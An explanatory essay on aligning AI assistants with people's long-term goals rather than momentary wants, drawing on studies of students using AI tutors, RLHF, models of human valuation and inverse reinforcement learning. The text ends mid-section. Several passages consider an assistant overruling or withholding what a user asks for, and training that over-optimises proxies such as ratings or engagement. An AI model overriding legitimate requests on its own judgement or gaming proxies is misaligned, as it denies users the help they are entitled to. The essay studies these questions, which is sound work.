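# Aligning AI systems with people's goals rather than their momentary wants

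## Wants, goals and rewards

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue, but this definition doesn't specify what counts as a goal. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, list six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (the ones their choices show), informed preferences, interests or values. These can conflict, often because what people want in the moment differs from what they pursue over months or years. Someone who wants to watch one more episode at midnight may also want to be awake at work all week. A developer who trains a system on human preferences has to choose which of these two kinds of wants it will serve. If the developer doesn't consider the choice, the result will depend on how the preference data was collected.

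A *momentary want* is whatever a person is drawn to or asks for at a given moment, whether or not it serves anything further. A *goal* is an outcome that a person pursues over time and uses to judge and organise their actions. Anna Salamon, in *Urges vs. Goals* (2012), drew a similar line between urges, which are concrete, automatic emotional pulls, and goals, which are things people tell themselves they are aiming at. A momentary want is a little broader than an urge, since it includes calm requests. Salamon gives the example of Joe, who prides himself on his ambition but spends his study hours looking out of the window. She denies that this makes his ambition fake, and she doubts that anyone could live by urges alone, since an oil change for her car, for example, is never what she most desires in the moment. But she also thinks that goals go wrong more easily than urges, and that some exist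 mostly for show, like that of a woman who insists she wants a job but barely looks for one and lives on loans from friends. An AI system that served stated goals and ignored urges would therefore make mistakes too.

### One request, three relations

A student with a programming exam in two weeks gets stuck on an exercise and asks an AI assistant for the finished solution. Her momentary want is that solution, but her goal is to be able to write programs in the exam, where she won't have an assistant.

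Many real students make this request. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, gave 885 students in an introductory course a chatbot that offered only hints, plus a "See Solution" button that lifted the restriction. Half of them pressed the button on at least one of three exercises, and 14% pressed it on all three. Their explanations show that the same click can relate to a student's goals in quite different ways.

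The want can be a *means* to the goal. One student used the answer to "work backwards" to the method, and others used it to check work they had already done. *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026), a study of how students seek help from AI while programming, similarly accepts direct solutions because they can get a stuck student moving again. If our student wants the solution only for the understanding it leads to, a hint that led there faster would serve her just as well.

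The want can be part of the goal, so that satisfying it achieves some of what the person is after. The exercises in Kapoor's course carried 0.1% of the course grade, so a student whose goal is the grade gets a little of it by submitting the solution, whether or not she learns anything. Some students do have this kind of goal. In *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026) asked 217 students in a Python course to write down their own goals and their own rules for using AI, and one answered, "I just want to pass the class and get my degree". But for many of the students who didn't use Kapoor's button, the goal included solving the problem themselves, which no assistant can do for them.

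A want can also conflict with the goal. "I honestly just got lazy," one of Kapoor's students wrote, and another asked the teachers not to offer "the option to be lazy". In the Python course, 21 of the 185 students who completed the final reflection had valued their own rules but dropped them anyway, typically when a deadline was close. These students were judging the want by their own goal rather than by a teacher's standard.

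Experiments suggest that the conflict between momentary wants and goals damages people's skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had online participants practise fraction problems, some with an AI assistant and some without, then took the assistant away for three final problems. In their second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, the AI group solved 71% of those problems and the control group 77%. Almost all of the loss was among people who had used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65%, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the few who ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group, so these subgroups probably differed from the start in ways the pretest missed. Participants also received a flat $3.40 for about fifteen minutes,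 with no penalty for wrong answers. Many of them may not have been trying to get better at fractions, in which case taking the answers didn't conflict with their goals.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite main result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI, and paid them partly based on performance. Students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took immediately afterwards without AI, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of the AI users had asked the chatbot to explain things. The gains faded for the 9% who mainly had it write for them. I wouldn't treat either trial as the general case, but both indicate that help that explains tends to leave people more able than help that replaces their work.

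Refusing what people ask for does not reliably serve their goals. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) randomly assigned 132 programming students to four versions of an AI teaching assistant. The version that answered with guiding questions, and could see both the problem and the student's code, got the worst ratings. Students who used it were also the least likely to be able to fully explain their work afterwards and used outside chatbots the most, although these two differences were not statistically significant.

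The request "give me the solution" doesn't show how what a person wants now relates to their goals, so the assistant needs to know something more about the person. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, distinguishes a user's "immediate desires" from their "final goals." It notes that someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but that the situation is different if they have expressed a desire to improve.

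### Reward, return and value

To train a system toward any target, a developer has to express that target in numbers. The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving feedback. A *reward* is a single number assigned to a single state, step or response, and a higher number means a better one. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto ask whether one number can adequately represent a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". They add that a goal should specify what to achieve and leave open how to achieve it. For the student, that means rewarding the assistant when the student becomes able to program. Rewarding it for each hint would lead it to give hints to students who no longer need them.

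Suppose the assistant can give a student either the solution or hints, and the effects play out over tonight's session, tomorrow's exercise and the exam. The rewards are invented. Passing the exam has a reward of 10 and failing has a reward of 0. A student who copied the solution has a 1 in 10 chance of passing, and one who worked through the hints has a 9 in 10 chance, so the expected exam reward is 1 for copying and 9 for using the hints.

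| | Tonight | Tomorrow | Exam | Return, γ = 0 | Return, γ = 0.5 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.75 | 5.71 |
| Hints | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 4.25 | 10.09 |

The *return* is the total of the rewards over the whole course of action, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), sets how much less: each further step multiplies a reward by γ once more, so the return here is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third. In lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an agent with γ = 0 is "myopic", because it counts only the immediate reward, and it becomes more farsighted as γ approaches 1. In the table, the solution wins when γ is below about 0.55 and the hints win above that. The student, the exam and the rewards are the same throughout. Only the *horizon*, how far ahead consequences count,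 has changed. (People's own discounting is less regular than this. Present bias, an extra weight on whatever is immediate, can make them reverse a preference as a temptation comes near.)

A *value function* gives the return to expect from a given state onward. With γ = 0.9, the state "copied the solution" at the end of tonight has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the state "worked through the hints" has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1. The evening with hints earned a reward of only 1, yet it left the student in a far better position. This is how the arithmetic keeps means apart from ends. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, make the same separation for human choice with a child in a kitchen. The kitchen has a reward of 0 and a chocolate bar a reward of 10, and opening the fridge leads to the chocolate with probability 0.9. The kitchen is a good place to be, but only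 because of what the child can reach from it. (Rigoli and Lennon use the word "value" for the reward numbers themselves. A value function is also a different thing from a person's values, which are what they care about.)

### Proxies and learned rewards

The table is based on the assumption that somebody knows the exam result and can score the assistant by it, but in practice the assistant never sees the exam. The *true objective* is what the student or the designer wants achieved, in this case her unaided ability in two weeks. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that developers optimise in its place. The rating she gives at the end of the chat would be a proxy. She might give the solution 9 out of 10 and the hints 5 out of 10, even though the hints do more to help her pass.

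Practice scores are a more respectable proxy, and teachers have long relied on them. They work as long as the main way to score well is to know the material, but an AI assistant gives students another way. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which students with a plain chatbot did 48% better than a control group in practice, then 17% worse on an exam taken without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises an experiment with 117 participants in which ChatGPT raised essay scores but made no detectable difference to knowledge gained. So the proxy can rise while the true objective falls or stays the same. The true objective may also be vaguer than it looks. A student interviewed for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) said that with AI, "I gain more knowledge, but less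 skill", so "learning programming" can mean at least two things, gaining knowledge or gaining skill.

For today's chatbots, the proxy is usually itself a trained model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Second, developers use those comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives higher scores to the kinds of responses people tended to prefer. Under the common Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores, so a lead of one point means A should win about 73% of the time. Third, developers adjust the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.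 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes methods that train directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. AI can supply some of the judgements too. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself ranks possible responses for use in training.

### Why an optimiser raises the stakes

A passive tool carries out one request. If the student looks up the solution at the back of a textbook, she gets what she wanted, the book stays the same, and she can decide not to look tomorrow. Any harm from the gap between her want and her goal happens only once.

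An *optimiser* changes its behaviour in whatever direction raises its score. In RLHF the training process is the optimiser, and it can turn a slight leaning among raters into a fixed habit of the chatbot. Suppose raters prefer the finished solution to a hint 55 times in 100, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a gap of 0.2 points, and the untrained chatbot gives each kind of response half the time. The best trade-off between score and drift multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β) and rescales, where β is the strength of the penalty on drifting. With β = 1 the trained chatbot gives the solution 55% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1 it does so 88% of the time, and with β = 0.05, 98%. The raters who preferred hints, nearly half of them, then have almost no influence. This happens even though the reward model's scores reproduce the raters' preferences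 exactly, because a weaker penalty lets training push the chatbot further towards the higher-scoring response.

Optimisation can also have effects that nobody intended. If a company scores its assistant by how often students come back, a student who never learns to program raises the score more than one who does. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a developer who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and is dismayed to find that it has also increased political polarisation. They argue that setting the scope of a goal correctly matters more as AI systems become more powerful, because a stronger system can push one subgoal further at the expense of the others. A rough proxy for what the student needs might be adequate when the optimiser is weak. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the true objective stops improving or gets worse.

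Korinek and Balwit divide delegating a task into identifying the goal, conveying it and turning it into action. When wants and goals conflict, the questions are slightly different. The first is whether the system should aim for what the student asks for tonight, what she is working toward, or some mixture. The second is how anyone can infer that target when the main evidence is her choices, including those she makes on lazy evenings. The third is what happens when a system optimises for the inferred target, since the inference will be imperfect.

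## How models of human valuation relate wants to goals

Whether an assistant should do what the student asks or help her with her exam depends partly on how the two are connected in her mind. Psychologists, neuroscientists and alignment researchers have proposed several models of how people come to value things. The models differ on whether a want and a goal are the same kind of thing, so they imply different targets for an AI system.

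### One reward function

The simplest model gives each person a single reward function, a rule that assigns a fixed number to every outcome. A goal is an outcome with a large number. Wants come from the same function, so the student wants the solution because it leads quickly to something that scores well. Her want and her goal conflict only because she hasn't looked far enough ahead or has miscalculated. On this model, an AI system should learn her function and maximise her reward over time, and it could overrule a want whenever it had calculated further ahead than she had. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), most current alignment methods assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. These methods include RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour.

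In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks whether AI systems should aim at a person's reward function, which he takes to be an innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad when learning what to value. Food and some social contact are innately rewarding, while people have to learn to value books, sports and particular friends. One argument for aiming at the reward function is that a person's other values all develop from it. Another is that a life that scored highly on it would probably contain good relationships and, if progress in learning is itself rewarding, knowledge and skill. However, electrical stimulation of the brain might score highly too. Butlin also doubts that people have just one reward function, because the brain seems to use several systems for learning values.

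Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, raise a more basic problem they call the "reward paradox". A video game awards points, but nature doesn't, so the brain has to work out for itself what the taste of an apple is worth. The answer depends on who is eating. A hamburger is worth less to someone who has just had lunch, is nervous before an exam, or is a committed vegetarian.

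A defender of the single function can reply that "hamburger when hungry" and "hamburger when full" are different outcomes, each with its own fixed value. Redefining outcomes this way can always preserve the model mathematically, but the description of each outcome then has to include the person's moods, principles and current goals, most of which an AI system can't observe. The system can then no longer infer a simple function from the person's choices.

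### Goals that create the reward

Juechems and Summerfield propose that the reward for an action depends on a person's goals. The body has setpoints for temperature, food and water, and an animal acts to close the gap between its current state and those setpoints. They suggest that people also form setpoints for money, health, professional status and moral worth. In their model, the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the person's distance from all of these setpoints together.

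Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student is 4 units short of being ready for her exam and 3 units short of sleep. By Pythagoras, she is 5 units from where she wants to be. An hour of study that closes one unit of the exam gap reduces that distance to 4.24, a reward of 0.76. An hour of sleep that closes one unit of the sleep gap gives a reward of 0.53. A few days later, she is 1 unit short on the exam and still 3 short on sleep. An hour of study now gives a reward of 0.16, and an hour of sleep gives 0.93.

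On this account, a want is the pull toward whichever action would most reduce the distance to a person's setpoints now. An AI system would help a person keep several goals in balance and would have to know when to stop, since study beyond the setpoint brings no further benefit. The account also helps explain why the single-function model does so well in laboratories. When a thirsty monkey works for water, the reduction in distance matches the amount of water delivered. The two stop matching as the monkey's thirst fades, which is when researchers usually end the session.

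In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) argue that people also value things differently before and after they commit to a goal. While choosing a goal, people weigh benefits and drawbacks carefully, sometimes to the point of paralysis. Once they are pursuing it, they are driven mainly by progress. Each step forward releases dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward, and reinforces the action that produced it. This is why people deliberate over which film to watch and then sit through a bad one, or lose hours to solitaire. In the background, they form a more balanced estimate of what the activity is worth, which influences their next choice.

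Their "active goal" lasts for hours or perhaps a few days, much less than the goals discussed so far. Finishing a game of solitaire counts as one. A distant goal can guide behaviour only through nearer ones, so the student's exam goal has to become a subgoal, something like "finish tonight's exercise". The finished solution would achieve that subgoal. Her want can therefore come from a subgoal she set for the exam and still work against her exam goal.

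A system built on this framework would give more weight to what people prefer when they are between activities than to what they ask for in the middle of one. But support for the framework is fairly loose. O'Reilly and colleagues began with everyday observations, such as children obsessed with Lego and an overflowing inbox, and their computer model shows that the mechanism could work but doesn't establish that brains use it.

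### Does reaching a goal add reward?

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, put the idea into an equation that they could test. They start from a familiar experience. Someone happily orders chocolate ice cream, notices that the cart also has pistachio, which they like more, and enjoys the chocolate less. The usual explanation is *range adaptation*, in which people rescale each outcome between the worst and the best on offer. Molinaro and Collins propose instead that the customer's goal was to get the best flavour, and that missing a goal costs some reward:

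reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × points

The goal signal is 1 if the person picked the best option available and 0 otherwise. The weight ω (omega) ranges from 0, where only the points count, to 1, where only the goal signal counts.

In an experiment to separate the two explanations, 50 people learned about two sets of three symbols. In each set, the symbols gave about 14, 50 and 86 points. The middle symbol of the first set was often the best choice, because it often appeared with only the 14-point symbol. The middle symbol of the second set was never the best choice, because it always appeared with the 86-point symbol. Under range adaptation, the two middle symbols have the same value, because they gave the same number of points and their sets had the same range. Under the goal model, the first has a higher value because it was the best choice more often. With the average fitted ω of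 0.46 and 50 points counted as 0.5, picking a middle symbol is worth 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73 when it is the best available and 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27 when it isn't.

When choosing directly between the two middle symbols, participants picked the first 76% of the time. They also estimated its worth at 56 points, compared with 39 for the other. The goal model was the best fit for about 83% of participants, and range adaptation was the best fit for 9%. Participants' choices followed the same pattern in a second sample of 55 and a control study of 50.

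Older data favor the goal model less clearly. Molinaro and Collins refitted three published data sets with 935 people in total. The goal model ranked first in two of them, and range adaptation was slightly ahead in the third. In the largest, with 800 people, the goal model ranked first of five models with a share of only 34%. Participants in that data set also had to choose between an option worth 2.5 points on average and one worth 0.75. They took the better one only 42% of the time, because it had been the worse option in the pair where they first saw it. An observer who inferred their preferences from these choices by assuming a single fixed reward function would wrongly conclude that they preferred fewer points.

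The goals in Molinaro and Collins's experiments lasted for seconds, and their model assumes that everyone was trying to pick the best symbol. They acknowledge that participants probably had several goals, such as finishing quickly, and that these may have conflicted. The experiments are good evidence that a goal can change what an outcome is worth to someone, but much weaker evidence about goals that last for months.

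Creating rewards from goals also takes effort. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) asked people to learn which key to press for each of six images. In some rounds, a correct press earned a point. In others, it produced an abstract picture that the researchers had just labelled as the goal. People learned from the pictures, but less well than from points, and their accuracy fell as the number of different goal pictures rose from one to four. In a second experiment, 51 people learned better when one feature, such as colour, identified every goal picture than when they had to check three features. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people compress a goal into a simple rule to free up memory.

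The simple rule was always correct in the experiment, but it may not be outside the laboratory. If the student simplifies her goal of being able to program into the rule "get the exercises done", she will find a copied solution rewarding. An assistant that learns from what she finds rewarding will learn that rule instead of her goal.

### Momentum

People sometimes pursue a goal mainly because they have already made a lot of progress toward it. This complicates the idea that, if goals create rewards, an AI system might simply help with whatever goal a person is pursuing. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, measured this tendency with a card game. Players collected three kinds of tokens: cats, hats and cars. Seven tokens of one kind completed a suit, which earned 10 points, and an incomplete suit earned nothing. In each round, a player chose which kind of token to try for.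 In each block of 30 rounds, one kind was easier to get than the others (an 80% chance against 20% in the most uneven blocks), and the easy kind changed with every block. Players kept their tokens when they switched, so they lost nothing by switching.

Suppose a player has five cats and one hat when a new block makes hats easier to get. The two missing cats will take 10 rounds on average, at a 20% chance per round, and the six missing hats will take 7.5, at 80%, so she should switch to hats. If she had six cats, she should stay, because the last one would take only 5 rounds on average. Sticking with an old goal is therefore sometimes sensible, and Aenugu and O'Doherty allowed for this by comparing people with a program that looks ahead and favours whichever suit it can finish soonest.

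In about 40% of rounds, the program chose a suit other than the one with the most progress. In those rounds, the 44 players in the first experiment and the 49 in the second chose the suit with the most progress more often than the program's choice, under every set of odds. They completed significantly fewer suits than the program did. In a third experiment, 67 players learned the odds at the start of each block, though not which kind of token was the easy one. They did better, but they still favored suits on which they had already made progress more than the program did.

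Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the pattern with *momentum*, the fraction of the goal completed multiplied by the current rate of progress. The five cats have a momentum of 5/7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the single hat has 1/7 × 0.8 = 0.11, so a player who follows momentum sticks with cats and waits longer for her points. In the first experiment, this model fitted 72% of players better than a model in which people find the easiest token and stay with it. That share fell to 58% when players knew the odds. In a fourth experiment, with 39 people and suits of four, six and eight tokens, momentum also fitted the results better than looking ahead did. A few players came close to the program's score.

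In simulations where the odds drifted gradually, momentum did almost as well as looking ahead and needed less calculation, but it fell behind when the odds reversed suddenly. According to *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, sticking to a goal saves mental effort, protects the goal from interference, and keeps people motivated when there is no immediate reward.

So if someone is still pursuing a goal, that is only modest evidence that they would choose it again. Suppose the student is most of the way through a course that no longer leads to the job she wanted. An assistant that infers her goal from her persistence will help her finish. One that urges her to quit at every setback would undermine her ability to finish anything. The third experiment suggests a compromise, in which the assistant tells her how the odds have changed and lets her decide.

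### Wanting, liking and considered goals

The models so far all produce a single quantity called reward. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that the brain separates "wanting", the pull toward something, from "liking", the enjoyment of it. In Juechems and Summerfield's summary of this theory, called incentive salience, an animal likes sugar because of a stored value, and its bodily state raises or lowers how much it wants the sugar now. Campero's *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) lists a computational version, in which a "liking" critic evaluates outcomes and a "wanting" actor adjusts behaviour.

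Animal studies fit the idea that valuation has separable parts. Juechems and Summerfield report that animals approach food more slowly as soon as they are full, regardless of their training. A more deliberate kind of valuation, the animal's expectation of what the food is worth, seems to change only after experience. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes a study in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then fed some of them until they were full and switched off the food supply. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones, and stopped only after they had eaten the food while full and found that it was no longer worth the effort.

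A person with a considered, long-term goal constantly has to choose which appetites to satisfy, and Juechems and Summerfield point out that incentive salience doesn't explain how an animal makes that choice. Such goals may also come with very little feeling. In the essay *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that the "yumminess" people feel when they imagine something measures how much they value it. A commenter, paul dfr, objected that having a room to sleep in matters enormously but produces almost no feeling. Giving up a treat to keep a promise can also feel bad, even to someone who values the promise more.

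If these systems are partly separate, a developer has at least three possible targets: what people want, what they like, and what they would decide on reflection. Clicks mostly track wanting, and later ratings are closer to liking. Neither measures the third, so a system meant to serve people's considered goals would have to ask about them. The choice of target matters most in addiction. In Berridge and Terry Robinson's account, repeated use can make a person want a drug more without liking it more, so a system that supplied the drug would serve only the wanting.

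### Reward as evidence

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell propose treating a feeling of reward as evidence about a person's values, which the person only partly knows, rather than as the target itself. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares values to a fictional character. Nobody can meet Harry Potter, but readers can still learn facts about him because hundreds of pages consistently describe one boy. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that one consistent valuation can summarise many of their reward signals. Wentworth and Lorell accept that people's reward signals might not allow such a summary.

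The proposal separates a change in someone's values from a discovery about them. Someone may believe that they value power and then feel sick at the thought of stepping on others to get it. If they would always have felt this way, they have learned about their values, not changed them. The proposal also allows for bad data. When half of a television screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the television is faulty, not that the character has become a blue square. Wentworth and Lorell similarly treat a drug rush as a fault in the signal.

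An AI system built on this model would treat requests, pleasures and stated goals as evidence of what a person values, and none would automatically take priority. It might reasonably suggest that the student try working through the problem for an hour, because neither she nor the system knows yet how much she would value having solved it.

Pleasures that people disown are a hard case for the model. For example, someone may feel pleasure at other people's pain but refuse to cause any. Wentworth and Lorell can say that the pleasure could come from a real value or a hardwired reaction, and that evidence for one makes the other less likely. Suppose each cause has a 50% chance of being present, independently, and either one is enough to produce the pleasure. Feeling the pleasure raises the probability of the real value to 67%. If the person then becomes certain that the hardwired reaction is present,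 the probability falls back to its original 50%. The pleasure is then no evidence either way about whether they value other people's pain, but the calculation gives them no reason to think that they object to cruelty. That reason has to come from other signals, such as horror at the idea of being cruel.

A critic commenting on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* presses this point using drugs as an example. Some people who feel a drug rush call it a trick played on their brain, and others call it wonderful and plan to repeat it. The critic thinks the difference is whether the idea of "myself taking the drug" feels good or bad, which may depend on what their friends would think. The reply in the same discussion is that the rush and the self-image are two different rewards, so the person can assign them different values. That lets the model describe a pleasure the person disowns, but it doesn't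 settle which of the two signals is faulty, which an AI system would have to determine to decide whether to help.

Another commenter raises the influence of upbringing. A child whose friends believe in hard work may come to feel good about dutiful work, but might have come to feel good about insight instead if their parents had praised solving puzzles. If other people can shape the reward signals, they can also shape the evidence those signals provide, and so can an assistant that someone talks to every day.

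### Where rewards come from

Some human rewards come from evolution. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses the term "vicarious selectors" for internal reactions that stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal that dislikes bitterness spits out a poisonous berry before it can do harm. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto described the idea formally. They defined the best reward function an animal could be born with as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness once the animal has learned from it. The rewards don't have to resemble fitness, so the best function can include a taste for sugar or novelty.

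Human rewards are therefore themselves proxies for fitness, but this doesn't mean that an AI system should pursue fitness instead, since very few people want an assistant that maximises the number of their descendants. A reward's evolutionary origin also doesn't show that the reward is harmless. Ainslie (2024) argues that addictions and adaptive choices work through the same reward process and can be distinguished only by their course over time.

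People also come to find new things rewarding during their lives. Rigoli asks whether learning can turn a means into an end. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. If they had wanted the cue only as a means to the sugar water, they should have stopped, so the cue had become an end.

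In related work by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a cue predicted food and then that a tone predicted the cue. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the cue but kept responding to the tone, which had never been paired with food. Rigoli also describes *imitative incentive learning*, in which a person adopts the goals that someone else is pursuing, and suggests that it may have evolved because it helps people learn from each other and cooperate.

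This makes it difficult to find a person's "real" goals by tracing them back to their source. The student may have started to care about grades because her parents did, or because good grades led to praise, but she may now care about them for their own sake. An assistant that dismissed every goal that began as a means to something else would dismiss most of what she cares about, including programming.

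### Many goals and no overall ranking

A broader objection to any model that gives people one overall measure of success is that people can rarely say how much each thing they care about should count. In Heylighen's shopping example, a buyer may care about price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability, and the list grows the longer they think about it. Hardly anyone can say whether safety matters three times as much as sustainability or one and a half times. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) define a goal as a ranking of possible experiences that changes with the situation. A rat in a maze prefers paths that lead to food when it is hungry and paths that lead to water when it is thirsty. The goal also determines which differences matter. If a walker only wants to reach the park, all routes are equivalent, but if they also want coffee on the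 way, it matters whether a route passes somewhere that sells it.

Some goals may not include a measure of success. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which an agent tries to bring about, from success metrics, which it uses to judge how valuable a state is. A person can have a target state without much of a success metric. *On Goal-Models* gives the example of someone who wants to build a great cathedral. They may have a detailed picture of how its parts should fit together but be unable to score a different cathedral, or to say how large a chance of one cathedral they would give up for a smaller chance of another. The essay describes goals like this as "local but deep", and utility functions as "global but shallow".

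One reply is that an AI system doesn't need an overall ranking. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* notes that a goal can sometimes rank the options in the area where someone has to act, even if it can't rank every possible state of the world. The ranking can also leave some pairs of options unranked. In a *partial ordering*, one option beats another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

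Suppose the student has two goals tonight, to learn and to get to bed. A worked explanation scores 3 for learning and 2 for speed, guiding questions score 3 and 1, and the bare solution scores 0 and 3. The explanation beats the guiding questions whatever weight she gives to each goal. Whether it also beats the bare solution depends on how much sleep matters to her. The assistant can therefore rule out the guiding questions without knowing her weights, and can ask her how much sleep matters to choose between the other two.

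A partial ordering is useful mainly when few goals are at stake. If two options score at random on each goal, independently and with no ties, one scores higher on every goal half of the time with two goals and about 6% of the time with five. With 24 criteria, a number Heylighen mentions, this happens about once in eight million comparisons. O'Reilly and colleagues' framework suggests that people usually have only a few goals active at once, but the inactive ones can still matter. At midnight, for example, the student may not be thinking about sleep at all. When neither option is better on every goal, an assistant can ask her or offer both. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot record that the choice is unresolved.

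## Inferring a goal from imperfect choices

An assistant can't ask about every trade-off, so it relies mostly on what people do: which button the student presses, which exercises she skips, when she stops for the night. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward function behind such behaviour.

### From behaviour to a reward function

An IRL algorithm needs a record of what someone did in each situation, a description of what each action leads to, and a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how people turn what they want into actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three usual assumptions. Under *optimality*, the person always takes an action with the highest expected return. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the person is more likely to take better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of an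 action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the expected return after taking it and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. Under *maximal causal entropy*, the person balances a high return against keeping their actions varied. The algorithm searches for a reward function that would produce the recorded behaviour if the chosen assumption were true.

Suppose the student takes the finished solution on eight evenings out of ten and works through hints on the other two. She chooses the solution four times as often as the hints, so with β = 1 its Q must be higher by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. But Q covers everything that follows from the action, including the exam. If the algorithm's model includes the fact that hints greatly improve her chance of passing, her choices can only be explained by her caring little about passing or finding hints very unpleasant, and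 the choices don't show which.

This ambiguity is called *partial identifiability*, and observing more evenings of the same kind won't remove it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate note that combining observations from several environments can reduce it. For example, if the student also took solutions in a course with no exam, that would suggest she dislikes hints. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change what she should do.

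### Reward R, minus R and zero

All of this takes the behavioural model as given. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an algorithm that must infer the behavioural model too. Their term *planner* covers everything that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including skill, bias and clumsiness. The planner and the reward function together produce the observed behaviour, but the algorithm can't observe either of them directly.

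Here are three pairs that fit a student who always takes the solution:

| How she chooses | Reward for the solution | Reward for hints | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Solution |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Solution |
| Indifferent: takes the solution whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Solution |

An assistant that believed she was rational would hand over solutions. If it believed she was anti-rational, it would withhold them, because they would be what she least wants. If it believed she was indifferent, it would have no reason to do either. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which belief is right. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and all three kinds of explanation still fit. Any reward function fits if the observer chooses a suitable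 planner. So whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function consistent with everything it has seen.

An anti-rational student seems a bizarre hypothesis, but an algorithm that prefers simpler hypotheses would barely penalise it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. The pairs in the table come very close to that minimum. To describe the indifferent student, a programmer writes out her behaviour and adds "ignore the rewards". For the rational student, the programmer gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and adds "pick the highest". The anti-rational version adds only two minus signs to the rational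 one.

A realistic account of a person is longer, because it has to specify which of their choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, can change how much they will pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the silly explanations over the realistic one.

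Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that last step but don't prove it, and program length depends on the programming language. A related result is less open to these objections. If we reversed the sign of every reward in the most realistic possible account of the student, and reversed the planner to match, the new account would predict exactly the same behaviour and be almost exactly the same length. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell what she wants from its opposite.

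Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the algorithm needs *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want or what counts as choosing reasonably. Observation alone can't supply them. Although nobody believes that the student is anti-rational, many people would believe that she wants to learn but keeps giving in to temptation, which also fits her copying.

### A preference that reverses

*Present bias* is the best-known way in which people depart from the standard models. The discounting in the earlier examples, a factor of γ per step, is *exponential*. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a common model of present bias, a person divides the reward by (1 + delay). Consider a reward of 6 and a reward of 10 that arrives two steps after it:

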